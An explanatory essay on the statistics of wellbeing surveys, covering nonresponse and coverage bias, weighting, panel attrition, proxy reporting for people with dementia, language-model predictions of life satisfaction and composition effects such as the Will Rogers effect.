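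He makes a similar argument about the world, writing that missing 300 to 350 million people might be acceptable as an undercount of up to 5% of everyone but is "scandalous" as an undercount of up to 25% of the poorest fifth. The second percentage is right only if every missing person belongs to the poorest fifth, which is unlikely because his total includes hospital patients of every income. Even if only half of them did, surveys would be missing more than a tenth of the poorest fifth, the people it is most important to count.

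Chávez Villegas and Samman add that everyone has a right to be counted, however small their group. This argument doesn't depend on the arithmetic, but it leaves open how much a statistics office should spend on finding each person.

### Ways of reaching the people left out

A statistics office could widen its frame by adding prisons, care homes and hostels to its list of addresses. Chávez Villegas and Samman point to a proposal from the US National Research Council to swear in staff of institutions as census agents. That may work for counting people, but a prisoner might not speak frankly about his life if an officer collects the form. Nomads need a different frame, and researchers have drawn reasonable samples by combining aerial or satellite surveys of livestock with local surveys.

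Administrative data, the records that prisons, hospitals and shelters keep for their own purposes, can help establish how many people are missing. These data are less reliable for homeless people, many of whom use no services. Volunteers and officials can also count homeless people on a single night, but they miss those in cars or on friends' sofas. A one-night count in Indianapolis in 2013 found 1,599 homeless people, while another study estimated between 4,800 and 8,000 for the year. The yearly figure is higher partly because more people are homeless at some point in a year than on any one night.

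None of these records contains a life satisfaction score, so correcting a wellbeing figure also requires a dedicated survey of people outside households. Carr-Hill warns that such surveys are expensive, often rely on proxy reports and are hard to combine with the main survey. However, a fairly small survey could be enough to correct the national average. If ONS interviewed 100 people chosen at random from the 2% outside households, and their scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.5 points, the margin of error for their average would be about half a point either way. Because people outside households make up 2% of the population, that would add only about 0.01 points of uncertainty to the national average.

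A separate figure for prisoners, or for care-home residents in one region, would need many more interviews. Choosing people at random also requires a list to choose from. Prisons and care homes have lists of their residents, but nobody has a list of people sleeping in cars.

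## People who are sampled but do not answer or drop out

Some people selected for a survey are out every time an interviewer calls, some refuse, and some take part once or twice and then stop. Unlike with prisoners and rough sleepers, whom most surveys could never have selected, the statistics office knows roughly how many of these people there are and where they live, but not how satisfied they are with their lives. In the UK's large surveys, they now outnumber the people who answer.

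### When nonresponse biases a mean

Nonresponse biases a mean only if the people who answer and those who don't differ in average satisfaction. This happens when people's chance of answering rises or falls with their wellbeing.

Let person $i$ have a life satisfaction score $s_i$ and a probability $\rho_i$ of answering if the survey selects them. People who are more likely to answer make up more of the respondents, so in a large sample the respondents' mean is close to

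$$\frac{\sum_i \rho_i s_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}$$

Write $\bar{\rho}$ for the average probability of answering, $\bar{s}$ for the true mean score and $\overline{\rho s}$ for the average of the two multiplied together. Subtracting the true mean from the respondents' mean gives the bias:

$$\frac{\overline{\rho s}}{\bar{\rho}} - \bar{s} = \frac{\overline{\rho s} - \bar{\rho}\,\bar{s}}{\bar{\rho}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\rho, s)}{\bar{\rho}}$$

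The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(\rho, s)$, measures how far the probability of answering, $\rho$, and satisfaction, $s$, rise and fall together. If people who are more satisfied are more likely to answer, the covariance is positive and the published mean is too high.

In a hypothetical country, 5% of adults are very dissatisfied and slightly less willing than others to talk to an interviewer. A survey approaches 10,000 people.

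| Group | People approached | Mean score | Response rate | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied | 500 | 3 | 25% | 125 |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 7.7 | 34% | 3,230 |
| All | 10,000 | 7.465 | 33.55% | 3,355 |

The respondents' mean is 7.525, which is 0.06 too high. The formula gives the same answer. With two groups, the covariance is the product of their shares, the gap in response rates and the gap in scores, or 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.09 × 4.7 ≈ 0.020. Dividing by 0.3355 gives 0.06.

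Few readers would care about a difference of 0.06 in a national mean. But dissatisfied people are 5% of the population and only 125 of the 3,355 respondents, or 3.7%. If they are the country's only low scorers, the published share of low scorers is about a quarter too low. If low scorers in the UK were less likely to answer by the same proportion, a published share of 5% would mean a true share of about 6.7%.

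This bias depends on the ratio between the response rates of dissatisfied people and everyone else, not on the overall response rate. If only one person in ten answered, but satisfied and dissatisfied people were equally likely to do so, the mean would not be biased. A survey with a 94% response rate would have the same bias as the invented one if about 70% of dissatisfied people and 95% of everyone else answered.

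The response rate limits how large the bias can be, because the bias equals the share of people who don't answer multiplied by the gap between the respondents' mean and the nonrespondents' mean. The formula for a coverage gap is the same, with people outside the frame in place of nonrespondents. If a third of people answer and nonrespondents are 0.3 points less satisfied on average, the survey mean is 0.2 points too high, which is as large as the whole fall in the UK mean since 2019.

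A survey that many people don't answer establishes very little about the national mean without some assumption about the nonrespondents. If a third of people answer and average 7.5 on a 0-to-10 scale, the true mean could be anywhere from 2.5 to 9.2. Both extremes are implausible, but concluding that the true mean is close to 7.5 still requires an assumption about the other two-thirds.

### Response rates in the UK

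*Annex A*, published by the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees the UK's official statistics, gives response rates for 14 household surveys. The latest rate is below 50% in all of them. Six of the surveys are shown here.

| Survey | First rate listed | Lowest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour Force Survey, January to March | 36.2% (2020) | 16.7% (2024) | 33.4% (2026) |
| Crime Survey for England and Wales | 70% (2018/19) | 42% (2022/23) | 46% (2024/25, provisional) |
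| Health Survey for England | 60% (2017) | 32% (2021) | 37% (2024) |
| Family Resources Survey | 50% (2018/19) | 23% (2020/21) | 31% (2024/25) |
| Health Survey Northern Ireland | 53% (2018/19) | 18% (2020/21) | 49% (2024/25) |
| National Survey for Wales | 54.2% (2018/19) | 18.7% (2024/25) | 18.7% (2024/25) |

The Labour Force Survey matters most here because it supplies many of the UK's wellbeing answers. Its response rate fell from 36.2% to 23.6% in the first year of telephone interviewing, when fewer renters took part, and to 16.7% by early 2024. It has since doubled, although ONS has also described participation in early 2026 as about a quarter of eligible households, presumably using a different definition. Response rates aren't strictly comparable between surveys either, because several changed their methods during these years.

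The recovery in the response rate since 2024 doesn't show that the wellbeing figures have become more accurate, though they may have. If the households that came back were mostly contented ones, the ratio between the response rates of contented and less contented households would have got worse while the overall rate improved.

### What weighting can and can't repair

Weighting corrects only for characteristics with known population totals, as the district of owners and renters showed, but sometimes that is enough. If all the dissatisfied people in the invented country, and nobody else, lived in rented flats, weighting the residents of those flats back up to 5% of adults would give exactly the right mean, 7.465.

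Suppose that dissatisfied people are equally common in every age group, region and type of housing. They make up 3.7% of respondents in each, so weighting these categories up or down leaves their overall share at 3.7%.

Real life is presumably somewhere in between, and weighting may fix very little of the problem there. Suppose 20% of adults rent and half of dissatisfied people are renters, so dissatisfaction is four times as common among renters as among owners. As before, 25% of dissatisfied people answer and 34% of others do, whether they rent or own.

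1. Among renters, 12.5% are dissatisfied, but they make up only 9.5% of the renters who answer.
2. Among owners, 3.1% are dissatisfied, but they make up only 2.3% of the owners who answer.
3. Weighting restores renters to 20% of the total, which gives 0.2 × 9.5% + 0.8 × 2.3%, or about 3.75%.

Without weights the share was 3.73%, and the truth is 5%. Weighting by tenure did almost nothing, even though tenure is a good predictor of dissatisfaction, because being a renter isn't what kept people from answering. Being dissatisfied was. In general, the bias left after weighting is

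$$\sum_c P_c\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_c(\rho, s)}{\bar{\rho}_c}$$

where $P_c$ is the share of the population in category $c$, and the covariance and the average response probability are those within the category. It is zero if wellbeing and willingness to answer are unrelated among people of the same category.

A statistics office can't solve the problem by weighting on life satisfaction itself, because it would first need to know how many people in the country are dissatisfied, which is what the survey is meant to find out. It can instead weight on more characteristics, such as health. Adding health would help if poor health both lowers people's satisfaction and stops them from answering, but it would help less if people don't answer because they are miserable, whatever their health.

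### Call attempts as a clue to the missing

Statisticians can't interview nonrespondents, but they can study the people they nearly missed. Someone who answers on the ninth call would have been a nonrespondent in a survey that stopped after eight.

Heffetz and Rabin (2013), in *Conclusions regarding cross-group differences in happiness depend on difficulty of reaching respondents*, applied this idea to the University of Michigan's Surveys of Consumers, which record how many times interviewers called each person. Women were happier than men among people who were easy to reach, but men were happier than women among those who were hard to reach. So whether the survey finds men or women happier could depend on how many calls the interviewers were willing to make.

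An invented example shows how the reversal works. Suppose 20% of adults answer after one or two calls, and among them women average 8.0 and men 7.8. Another 10% answer only after many calls, and among them women average 7.4 and men 7.6. The remaining 70% never answer.

| Assumption about people who never answer | Women's mean | Men's mean |
|---|---|---|
| They resemble the average respondent | 7.80 | 7.73 |
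| They resemble hard-to-reach respondents | 7.52 | 7.64 |
| They continue the trend (women 6.8, men 7.4) | 7.10 | 7.50 |

A published average normally relies on the assumption in the top row, at least among people with the same weighting characteristics. Heffetz and Rabin suggest that it might be better to give more weight to hard-to-reach respondents, as in the middle row, or even to extrapolate the trend, as in the bottom row. A statistics office might hesitate, because extrapolating from these invented figures turns a small lead for women into a lead of 0.4 points for men and relies on guesses for 70% of the population.

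The result also covers only one question in one survey, but Heffetz went on to test it on much more data. The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a large US telephone health survey, asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied). In *Web Appendix for Difficulty to Reach Respondents and Nonresponse Bias*, Heffetz and Reeves (2017) sorted 1.48 million answers from 2005 to 2008 by the number of calls made to reach each person. Adding their estimated gap between the sexes to the men's mean gives the women's mean.

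| Calls | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.369 | 3.371 | 3.370 |
| 2 to 3 | 3.384 | 3.382 | 3.383 |
| 4 to 7 | 3.401 | 3.388 | 3.393 |
| 8 or more | 3.403 | 3.391 | 3.396 |

The differences are in the same direction as in the Michigan data, but they are tiny. Women's lead among people who answered the first call is not statistically significant. When Heffetz and Reeves controlled for income, age, education, marital status and other characteristics, women were ahead however many calls it took to reach people, although their lead still shrank from 0.041 to 0.029. The surveys also asked different questions, as the Michigan survey asked about happiness the day before.

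Other comparisons changed more. Among people under 50 who answered the first call, those with a child at home were 0.121 points more satisfied than those without. The difference was only 0.080 points among those who took eight or more calls to reach. People aged 70 and over were more satisfied than people in their fifties, but that difference also fell, from 0.082 to 0.049 points.

The last column of the table shows that people who took more calls to reach were slightly more satisfied, which is evidence against the assumption that surveys mainly miss unhappy people. The difference between the top and bottom rows is equivalent to about 0.09 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If the trend continued among people who never answered, the published mean would be slightly too low. The survey could still miss low scorers, because the average can rise even as the number of very dissatisfied people grows,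 if enough contented people offset them.

Many people are probably hard to reach because they are busy. *Difficulty to Reach Respondents and Nonresponse Bias* (Heffetz and Reeves, 2016) examined three US government surveys and found that hard-to-reach respondents tended to be younger, better educated and better off, and were more likely to have a job. Differences remained among people of the same age, sex, race and education. For example, after adjusting for such characteristics, unemployment in 2012 and 2013 was 8.0% among people reached on the first visit and 6.5% among those who took three or more visits.

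Heffetz and Reeves also used the health survey to check the official weights, which match the sample to the population on up to 12 sets of characteristics, including education, marital status and home ownership. With these weights, the adjusted obesity rate still fell from 29.4% among people who answered the first call to 26.1% among those who took seven or more. This is fairly strong evidence that even good weights can fail to remove the link between people's answers and how hard they are to reach. The test covered obesity rather than life satisfaction, but there is no obvious reason why weights would work better for a question about feelings.

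### Are nonrespondents like people who are hard to reach?

These findings are informative about nonrespondents only if nonrespondents resemble the people who answered late. Heffetz and Reeves could not test that directly, and the studies they review have conflicting results.

Lin and Schaeffer had court records of child support for both respondents and nonrespondents, and found that the trend among respondents mostly did not extend to nonrespondents. But the researchers had never located most of them, so these nonrespondents were unlike people who don't pick up the phone. Kreuter, Müller and Trappmann had official records for people in Germany who received unemployment benefits. Including hard-to-reach people brought their sample closer to the population, but those people also gave less accurate answers. For the question of whether they received benefits, the extra inaccuracy outweighed the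 improvement in the sample.

An experiment by Keeter and colleagues is the best evidence that nonresponse isn't a serious problem. They ran the same telephone survey twice, once over five days with a response rate of 36% and once over eight weeks with a rate of 61%. The samples differed in demographic make-up, but most other results differed little. Data from the US General Social Survey are also fairly reassuring, since only limited differences between quick and slow respondents remain after controlling for characteristics such as age, education and income. But even the longer telephone survey missed 39% of the people sampled, and the experiment can't show what they would have said.

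The number of calls is a crude measure of how hard people are to reach, because it doesn't distinguish a nurse on night shifts from a man who no longer opens the door. Interviewers who keep calling will eventually find the nurse at home, but they may never get an answer from the man, whose wellbeing is more likely to be low. The small rise in satisfaction as the number of calls increases may therefore be a good guide to people who are out a lot but a bad guide to people who refuse.

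### Dropping out of a panel

A panel survey can repeatedly lose the same kind of people. In the earlier example, dissatisfied people are 3.7% of respondents. Suppose the survey interviews everyone five times, and between interviews keeps 90% of satisfied people and 85% of dissatisfied ones. By the fifth interview, 66% of the satisfied people and 52% of the dissatisfied remain, and the dissatisfied make up 3.0% of respondents. A retention gap of five percentage points between interviews is small enough to escape notice, but the panel ends up with three-fifths of the dissatisfied people it should have.

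In the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households every year, people who are about to drop out report lower life satisfaction than people who stay. Satisfaction is also very low among those who answer by post, which the panel offers as a last resort to people reluctant to take part.

People who are about to quit a panel may give lower scores because they are less satisfied with their lives, or because they are tired of the survey and the interview irritates them. These explanations have opposite implications for the published mean. If a woman whose life satisfaction is 4 answers 4 and then quits, the panel's mean rises and moves away from the truth. If a woman whose life satisfaction is 8 answers 7 out of boredom and then quits, the mean also rises (assuming it was above 7), but the panel has lost an answer that was too low.

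Interviewer turnover can partly separate low motivation from unhappiness as explanations for the low scores people give before they drop out. When an interviewer leaves the job, households get a stranger the following year, and some people who had little enthusiasm for the survey take the chance to stop. Their unhappiness didn't make the interviewer leave, so if they had already given low scores the year before, low motivation is a better explanation than an unhappy life. The German data suggest that they had. The effect was strongest among younger people and came mainly from those who lived with a spouse or had a child at home, which fits the idea that busy people want to get the interview over with.

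This approach depends on interviewers leaving for reasons unconnected with the people they visit. If they tend to give up on districts where people are unhappy and unfriendly, an interviewer's departure would be a sign of low wellbeing. The finding also applies only to people who dropped out partly because their interviewer changed. Others may well drop out because they are depressed or their marriage has broken up, and the German result doesn't rule that out.

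The effort put into keeping people in a panel also affects its results. Heffetz and Reeves cite a simulation by Pudney and Watson in which the main British and Australian household panels made fewer call attempts. Both panels ended up with different samples and different figures for disability, ill health and employment. Some people leave panels because they die or emigrate, which also removes them from the population.

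### When repeated interviews change the answers

Attrition changes who is in a panel, but repeated interviews also change how the remaining members answer, an effect called panel conditioning. Someone asked every year to rate her life may start to think about it more carefully, remember last year's number and repeat it, or stop trying to impress the interviewer, so her score could change even if her life does not.

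These two effects are easy to confuse because both make long-standing panel members differ from the general population. Suppose a panel starts with a mean of 7.5. Four years later the remaining members average 7.3, while a fresh sample of the population still averages 7.5. In the first survey, the members who stayed averaged 7.7, so those who left were less happy on average. Comparing only the two later averages would wrongly suggest that the panel had lost some of its happier members.

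1. Attrition raised the mean by 0.2, from 7.5 to 7.7, because less satisfied people left.
2. The people who stayed then lowered their own scores by 0.4, from 7.7 to 7.3, while the general population's mean did not change.

Conditioning is a likely cause of the 0.4 difference, though not the only one. The people who stayed are also four years older, so a full analysis would compare them with newcomers of the same age. Some people chosen for the fresh sample also did not respond.

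Real panels show such differences. In the US Current Population Survey, which interviews households eight times, some results vary systematically with how many interviews people have already given. Heffetz and Reeves used only first interviews for this reason, and note that researchers are still investigating the causes. In the German panel, people report higher life satisfaction when somebody new interviews them. Perhaps they overstate their satisfaction to a stranger and are franker with an interviewer they know, in which case the later answers would be more accurate.

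The UK's annual wellbeing figures mix first and fifth interviews, so both effects could be present. If the mix and the effects are the same every year, they distort the level of the mean but not its trend. It is doubtful that they stayed the same, because the survey's response rate fell from 36.2% to 16.7% and then rose to 33.4% within six years.

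## People who cannot answer for themselves

Unlike the man who no longer opens the door, some people couldn't tell an interviewer how satisfied they are with their lives even if they wanted to. A two-year-old has no view of her life as a whole, and many people with advanced dementia or a severe intellectual disability can't form one or can't express it.

Official surveys mostly leave these people out. ONS asks its wellbeing questions only of people aged 16 and over. It also omits care homes and bans proxy reports, in which one person answers for another, and this excludes many of the adults who can't answer for themselves. The ban is defensible because ONS values these questions for letting people decide for themselves what matters in their lives, and a husband's answer for his wife would partly reflect what matters to him.

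### Inability and bad questions

To answer the standard question, respondents have to understand it, judge their life as a whole, turn that judgement into a number from 0 to 10 and say the number aloud, often over the telephone. Someone who can do all of this except speak still has an opinion, but the survey isn't equipped to collect it. A person without speech may need a letter board, and someone who struggles with numbers may be able to choose between five faces.

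An interviewer can distinguish a person who is unable to answer from a badly designed question by changing the question and checking whether the answers are consistent. A respondent who picks the same face the next day, and still picks it when the order of the faces is reversed, has probably answered the question, while one who always points to the face on the right probably hasn't.

People with dementia seem to lose the ability to answer for themselves fairly late. Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives in explaining the difference*, cite evidence that people with mild to moderate dementia can rate their own quality of life reliably. According to *Development of consensus-based considerations for use of adult proxy reporting*, people who score 10 or less out of 30 on a common test of mental function may be unable to complete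 one of the main dementia questionnaires. A survey that excluded everyone diagnosed with dementia would miss many people who could have answered.

### Two ways of asking somebody else

An interviewer can ask a daughter what her mother would say about her life, or how good the daughter thinks her mother's life is. The daughter might reply that her mother would call it fine but that she herself thinks it is miserable. A statistics office filling in a missing life satisfaction score needs the mother's likely answer, but researchers have mostly collected the proxy's own opinion. Engel and colleagues gathered 635 comparisons between self-ratings and proxy ratings from 96 dementia studies, and in 79% of them the proxies gave their own view. In 10%, proxies were asked for the answer the person would give, and in the rest it was unclear which was wanted.

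The two questionnaires in the table below differ in whose view they ask for. The family version of QOL-AD asks for the relative's own view, though a few researchers have reworded it, while DEMQOL asks carers to answer as the person would. QOL-AD has 13 questions and a total from 13 to 52. The last two columns of the table convert the totals to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Questionnaire and viewpoint | Self-rating | Proxy rating | Self (0 to 10) | Proxy (0 to 10) |
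|---|---|---|---|---|
| QOL-AD, proxy's own view | 34.7 | 30.4 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| QOL-AD, as the person would answer | 35.7 | 31.4 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| DEMQOL, as the person would answer | 92.2 | 94.3 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

Engel and colleagues treat DEMQOL as the only measure on which proxies report a better life than the people themselves do. This is probably an artefact of the different scoring ranges. *A cohort study of the impact of COVID‐19* explains that the carers' version has three extra questions, so its totals run from 31 to 124, while those of the self-rated version run from 28 to 112. On the same scale, the proxies' scores are about 0.8 points lower. Proxy scores are also slightly lower on a related index, DEMQOL-U (0.69 against 0.74), although that difference could be due to chance.

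The review's main result is an average gap of 0.53 standard deviations when proxies give their own view and 0.25 when they try to answer as the person would (Engel and colleagues). DEMQOL totals supply 18 of the 62 comparisons behind the smaller figure, so the artefact may have made it too small. Two studies that tried both approaches with the same people provide better evidence. In one, people with dementia rated themselves at 34.7 on QOL-AD, while their carers gave 32.1 when answering as the person would and 29.5 when giving their own view. The other study found the same order on a general health measure. Asking proxies to answer as the person would seems to narrow the gap but doesn't remove it.

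Proxies rate wellbeing too low on average, and a statistician could correct for that by adding a constant. Their disagreement with individuals' own answers is harder to correct. Six studies measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor, and the pooled result was 0.3. Removing a constant gap of half a standard deviation would raise that only to about 0.34. So an adjustment might correct the average for a care home, but the proxies would still often be wrong about which residents were unhappy.

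### Why proxies usually give lower ratings

People with dementia often compare themselves with others of their age, while relatives tend to compare them with the person who used to drive and do the crossword. Care staff may compare a resident with the others on the corridor, and they tend to give higher ratings than families do. Engel and colleagues draw part of this from *Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures for people living with dementia* (Griffiths, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which studied 726 people in 50 English care homes. Staff may also be judging the care they themselves provide.

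A carer who is exhausted or depressed may rate the other person's life as bleaker than it is. Proxies also agree better with the person about things they can see, such as walking, than about feelings. In *Quality of Life Assessments in Individuals With Young-Onset Dementia and Their Caregivers*, a small study, carers' scores were about 15 points lower than patients' on social life and 11 points lower on psychological wellbeing. The six-point difference on physical health was not statistically significant.

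People who lose an ability often adapt by coming to want different things, and their relatives may not notice. *Disease severity accounts for minimal variance of quality of life* found that people with more severe dementia did not rate their lives as worse, whereas several of the carers' measures showed a small decline with severity. Adaptation would fit this pattern, but so would loss of awareness. Apart from its items on emotions, the DEMQOL questionnaire asks how worried people have been about things such as their memory (*DEMQOL and DEMQOL-Proxy*), and a man who is unaware of his memory loss will not be worried about it. His high score may be a poor guide to how much help he needs but still a true report of how he feels, so whether it is a mistake depends on what the survey is for.

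People with locked-in syndrome are almost entirely paralysed but conscious, so loss of awareness can't explain their answers to wellbeing questions. Many communicate by moving their eyes. In a survey published by Bruno and colleagues in 2011, 72% of the 65 respondents said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*. Relatives and carers tend to assume that patients' wellbeing is worse than patients report, according to Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*.

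The survey also had less cheerful results. Only 21% of respondents spent most of the day on activities they considered important, 40% were dissatisfied with their part in social life, 58% would not want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped, and 7% wished for euthanasia. Bruno and colleagues approached 168 members of a French patients' association, but only 91 replied, and 26 of those left too many gaps, so 65 replies were usable. If none of the other 103 people were happy, the share of happy people among all 168 would be 28%, and if all of them were, it would be 89%. A later study followed 39 patients from 2007 to 2013 and found that nearly three-quarters had a stable or improved quality of life, but it could include only people who lived long enough to answer twice.

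At least 47 people with locked-in syndrome said in the survey that they were happy, though many outsiders would expect the condition to make happiness impossible. But the survey can't establish that most people with the syndrome are happy.

### Is a proxy better than silence?

Leaving people out of a national mean amounts to assuming that they are as satisfied as everyone else. The argument for letting a proxy, such as a daughter, answer for them is that she knows them, so her report, even if biased, is likely to be nearer the truth than the national average.

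That depends on how satisfied the missing people are. Let $m$ be the mean for people who answer, $\mu$ the true mean for those who can't, and $b$ the average error of their proxies. Proxies give a better estimate of the group's mean when

$$|b| < |m - \mu|$$

Suppose proxies give ratings that are 1.1 points too low, as on QOL-AD, and people who answer for themselves average 7.5. If the missing people's true average is 5, their proxies will put it at 3.9, which is much closer to the truth than 7.5. If their true average is 7, the proxies will put it at 5.9, and the office would have been more accurate if it had assumed they were like everyone else. The locked-in survey is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

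The error is also likely to be largest for the people who most need a proxy. In Engel and colleagues' review, when proxies gave their own view, their ratings differed from self-ratings by 0.39 standard deviations in mild dementia, 0.74 in moderate and 1.28 in severe, though the last figure is based on only four comparisons. Beyond that stage nobody can measure the difference, because there is no self-rating to compare with.

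Proxies are more useful for tracking change than for measuring levels, because a constant error cancels out. If care home residents' wellbeing fell from 4 to 1 over a winter, relatives who always rated it one point too low would still report a fall of about three points, although the bottom of the scale would hide some of it.

Proxies have problems besides bias. Some people have nobody to speak for them. The sample used in *DEMQOL and DEMQOL-Proxy* had 1,434 people with memory problems but only 1,030 family carers, and people without a carer may well be lonelier than the rest. A gloomy proxy report could also encourage a doctor to think a life not worth prolonging. And once a survey accepts proxies, it becomes tempting to ask a daughter instead of her parent because the daughter answers faster. Engel and colleagues conclude that proxy reports should complement people's own answers, not replace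 them. A survey could sensibly ask the person first, then ask the proxy both for their own view and for how they think the person would answer, and publish the proxy results separately from the national mean. ASCOT, a social care questionnaire, already asks proxies for both viewpoints.

### England's Adult Social Care Survey

Every year, councils in England post a questionnaire to a sample of the adults whose long-term care they fund or manage, including those in care homes. People who find questionnaires hard get much more help with this survey, which the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) oversees, than with the national wellbeing questions. Under DHSC's *Guidance for the adult social care survey, England* for 2025 to 2026, everyone with a learning disability gets a plain English version, with pictures and each question on its own page, unless they ask for something else. Councils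 can also send large print, and must supply Braille, easy-read or audio versions to people who request them. DHSC provides translations into 17 languages. Someone who can't manage the form even with a helper can ask for an interview.

The quality-of-life question has seven answers in words, from "so good, it could not be better" to "so bad, it could not be worse". Respondents don't have to turn a life into a number, but the answers don't convert neatly to the ONS scale.

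Many people who receive social care need help to answer a survey. *Personal social services ASCS report, England* covers 2024 to 2025, when about 60,500 people returned a questionnaire, a response rate of 24%. DHSC weighted the results to represent all 643,050 people receiving this care. Fewer than a quarter had no help. Somebody read the questions to 47.7% of people, wrote down the answers for 37.0%, and answered for 8.2% without asking them.

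A neighbour who only writes down a person's answers doesn't change them, but one who talks the questions through may influence them. The 8.2% are proxy reports in a survey of people's own views, and the published results combine them with the rest. About 10.3% of people rated their quality of life as bad or worse. If proxies were twice as likely as everyone else to choose those ratings, they would account for about 15% of them.

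A quarter of people had help from a care worker. DHSC says that helpers must not be involved in delivering the person's services, because people may hesitate to criticise them. It admits that the rule is hard to apply when people feel comfortable with certain staff.

Even this survey leaves out the people least able to answer. Councils remove anyone they know to lack the mental capacity to consent, and Ipsos MORI's *Representativeness of Adult Social Care Surveys* (2021) recorded concern about the exclusion. If a council has already drawn such a person, it replaces them with someone of similar age who gets similar support in a similar place, so a care-home resident who can consent stands in for one who can't. The sample stays the same size, and the results still describe a population that includes the people removed.

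The law on mental capacity and the survey's ethical approval require consent, so councils can't ignore a person's inability to give it. But someone who can't consent may still be able to answer questions. For example, a woman may be unable to follow an explanation of how the council will use her data but still be able to say that she is lonely.

When people can't answer in any format, the remaining option is to observe them. With QOL-D, a dementia scale, nursing staff or relatives report signs such as restlessness, positive and negative mood, and attachment to other people. Observation can pick up distress that nobody has asked about. But observers have to interpret what they see, since restlessness might mean pain or boredom, and they can describe only how a person seems to feel, not how satisfied the person is with their life.

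### Language models as proxies

A language model can produce a life satisfaction score for anyone from a description of them. This would be much cheaper than interviewing, and it makes the model a new kind of proxy, one that has had no contact with the person.

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2025) tested how well language models could predict the wellbeing scores of 64,000 people in 64 countries who had answered the World Values Survey. It compared the models' predictions with people's actual answers and with predictions from ordinary statistical methods. The models made systematic errors in poorer countries and countries with little presence online, apparently because they had learned mainly from text about richer places and applied the priorities of people there to everyone. Newer models may do better. But household surveys also have trouble reaching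 nomads and people in slums, so the predictions may be least reliable where a statistics office would most want to use them.

The test has a more basic limit, which a better model wouldn't remove. The predictions could be checked because all 64,000 people had answered for themselves, which people with advanced dementia can't do. A model that did well on people with mild dementia might be wrong about people with severe dementia, and researchers would have no self-reported scores with which to detect the error.

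Even accurate predictions can hide low scorers. The best prediction of a person's score from their circumstances is the average for people in the same circumstances, and these averages vary less than individual scores. If actual scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the correlation between predicted and actual scores is $r$, the best linear predictions have a standard deviation of $r\sigma$.

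In an invented population of 10,000 with a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1.8, about 480 people will answer 4 or below if scores follow a bell curve and people round to whole numbers. With a correlation of 0.5, the predictions have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.9, and only about four people get a predicted score of 4 or below. An analyst could restore the spread by adding random variation, but then who got a low score would depend heavily on chance.

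A model's prediction also changes only when the data it has about the person change. If a care home cuts its night staff and a resident spends the winter frightened, her predicted score stays the same because her age, income and diagnosis have not changed, though her daughter might notice her fear on the next visit.

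## Averages that change when nobody's life does

An average can change even when nobody's life does. In the hypothetical town, 980 adults average 7.5, and 40 of them score 4. If 20 of those 40 move away, the average rises to 7.57, although nobody still in the town is any more satisfied. That rise is bigger than the fall ONS announced in 2019.

A composition effect is a change in an average that comes from a change in which people it covers, not from a change in anyone's wellbeing. Deaths, migration, house moves, dropout from a panel and official decisions about whom to count all produce composition effects.

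### Splitting a change into two parts

In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the standard way of measuring a composition effect. *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023) explains that she designed it for differences between two rates, such as death rates. It therefore suits the share of people with low scores, and the same arithmetic works for a mean.

Suppose half the district's residents own their homes and average 8 in satisfaction, while the other half rent and average 6. Over the next year, some renters leave and homeowners replace them, and both groups become slightly less satisfied.

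| Group | Share, year 1 | Mean, year 1 | Share, year 2 | Mean, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 50% | 8.0 | 60% | 7.9 |
| Renters | 50% | 6.0 | 40% | 5.9 |
| District | 100% | 7.0 | 100% | 7.1 |

Let $p_k$ be the share of residents in group $k$ and $s_k$ the group's mean, with a second subscript for the year. Then

$$\bar{s}_2 - \bar{s}_1 = \sum_k \frac{p_{k1}+p_{k2}}{2}\,(s_{k2}-s_{k1}) + \sum_k \frac{s_{k1}+s_{k2}}{2}\,(p_{k2}-p_{k1})$$

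1. The first sum is the change within groups. Here it is 0.55 × (−0.1) + 0.45 × (−0.1) = −0.1.
2. The second sum is the effect of changing shares. Here it is 7.95 × 0.1 − 5.95 × 0.1 = +0.2.

The district's mean rose by 0.1 because the shift towards owners added 0.2 and the fall in satisfaction took away only 0.1.

The formula uses the average of the two years' figures as weights. Using only the first year's figures would leave a third term, for the interaction between the change in shares and the change in scores, which Kitagawa also allowed for. In the district this term is zero because both groups' means fell by the same amount.

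The method needs only each group's share and mean, so anyone can apply it to published tables. To account for many characteristics at once, economists usually use a regression version, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of it.

A characteristic that is closely related to wellbeing produces a composition effect only if its share of the population changes. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* points out that changes in the racial mix may do little to explain why the poverty rate differs between two years, even though race may largely explain who is poor in a given year.

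### The Will Rogers effect

Suppose area A has three residents, who score 8, 8 and 5, and area B has three, who score 4, 3 and 2. The resident who scores 5 moves from A to B, and everyone's score stays the same.

| | Scores in A | Mean of A | Scores in B | Mean of B | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8, 8, 5 | 7 | 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 5 |
| After | 8, 8 | 8 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 3.5 | 5 |

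The average rises in both areas, although nobody's life has improved. The name comes from a joke, usually credited to the comedian Will Rogers, that the people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

If $n$ people in A average $a$, and $m$ people in B average $b$, then moving a person with score $x$ from A to B changes the two means by

$$\frac{a-x}{n-1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{x-b}{m+1}$$

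Both averages rise whenever the mover's satisfaction, $x$, is below the average in the area they leave, $a$, and above the average in the area they join, $b$.

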